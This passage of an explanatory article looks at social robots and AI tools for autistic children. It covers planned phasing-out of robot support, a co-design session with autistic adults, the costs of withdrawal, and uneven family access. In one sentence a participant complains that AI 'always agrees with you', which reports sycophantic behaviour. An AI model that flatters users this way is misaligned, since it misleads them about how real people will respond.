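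| 1–2 | Plays the whole game with the child | A parent watches and learns the game |
| 3–4 | Starts the game, then asks the child to invite someone | A parent or sibling takes over halfway through |
| 5–6 | Only reminds the child of the rules | The child plays with a parent or sibling |
| 7–8 | Stays in the cupboard | The child tries the game with a classmate |

The plan should set a date for reviewing how much the child works with the robot. If therapists wait until the child succeeds with a person before reducing the robot's part, a child who makes no progress will keep the robot longest and may get the least practice with people. If the child is still struggling at the review date, a therapist could change the activity or take over some sessions instead of prescribing more of the same.

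Companies may have little reason to design robots that children eventually stop needing, because they could lose subscriptions. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about apps whose business depends on engagement and data. A school could partly solve this by renting a robot for a fixed term and asking the supplier to report what children can do without it.

### "To live without it"

Some autistic people have asked for this kind of design. *Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (Zohar, Benhamou and Laban, 2026) describes a 90-minute online session in which five autistic men aged 18 to 52 discussed what a robot for practising social situations should do. One of the researchers is also autistic.

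The word "replacement" came up before the group had discussed any features. One man said, "The robot should teach us to live without it." Another compared the robot to training wheels, which help a child at first but stop the child from learning to balance if they never come off.

They also wanted a robot that would argue with them. One complained that AI "always agrees with you", which teaches people to expect more success than they will have with others. They suggested letting users choose different characters to practise with, including a formal official and an 80-year-old Polish man. Before a session, the user would state a goal, such as seeming reliable to an interviewer, and the robot would give feedback on that goal.

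Some evidence supports realistic practice. Zohar and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 studies in which the realism of the training was among the strongest predictors of transfer. A child might practise joining a noisy game with a robot that sometimes says no. The practice should probably start gently, because a refusal that an adult finds useful could upset a six-year-old.

The session can't establish what most autistic people want, since these men were imagining a robot, not testing one, and children may want different things from it. But the men raised the question of what kind of contact a robot is preparing someone for, which designers of children's robots could easily miss. Zohar and colleagues warn that training based only on non-autistic manners may teach autistic people to hide how they naturally communicate, which can be exhausting. A robot could lead a child back to people by helping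 the child explain that they listen better without eye contact, or meet other autistic children.

### What can these designs cost?

Reducing a robot's use can remove comfort a child relies on. In the withdrawal trial, one mother whose child kept the robot said upsets that used to last more than half an hour now ended in about 20 minutes.

The trial limited earlier use of the robot to three months, partly to reduce the risk of dependence, and it excluded children with significant aggression or self-injury. Its results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a child who has relied on a robot for two years. An adult should find another way to help that child calm down before reducing the robot's use.

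Some tools shouldn't be phased out. A child who can't speak may use assistive AI to turn symbols into sentences, and taking it away to encourage "real" conversation would remove the child's means of conversing. Planned reduction suits tools for practising a skill, but children may need lifelong access to tools that let them communicate with other people. A single product can serve both purposes, so a therapist might phase out a robot's turn-taking game but keep the function that says the child's words aloud.

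A different problem with designs that depend on adults is that some adults have no time, as parents in Ho and colleagues' picture-book study pointed out. Others can't get started: in Peru, 166 of the 1,174 caregivers assigned to the chatbot couldn't connect to it at first because they lacked a phone or had trouble setting it up. These families were poorer and less educated on average, so a programme that helps children through their parents can miss those whose parents have the least money and education.

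Requiring an adult to be present could make this worse. If a reading robot works only when a parent sits down with it, a child whose mother works evenings has neither to read with. If the child can use it alone, it may become their usual company at bedtime. One compromise is to let the child use the robot alone for a short, approved story, then save one question to ask their mother at breakfast. This would take two minutes of her time instead of 20, though nobody seems to have tested whether families would keep it up.

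An older sister, a grandparent on the phone or a volunteer at an after-school club could play the next round or answer the question instead of a parent. A school that lends out a robot should ask each family who is likely to do this, and offer somebody from the school if the family can't name anyone.
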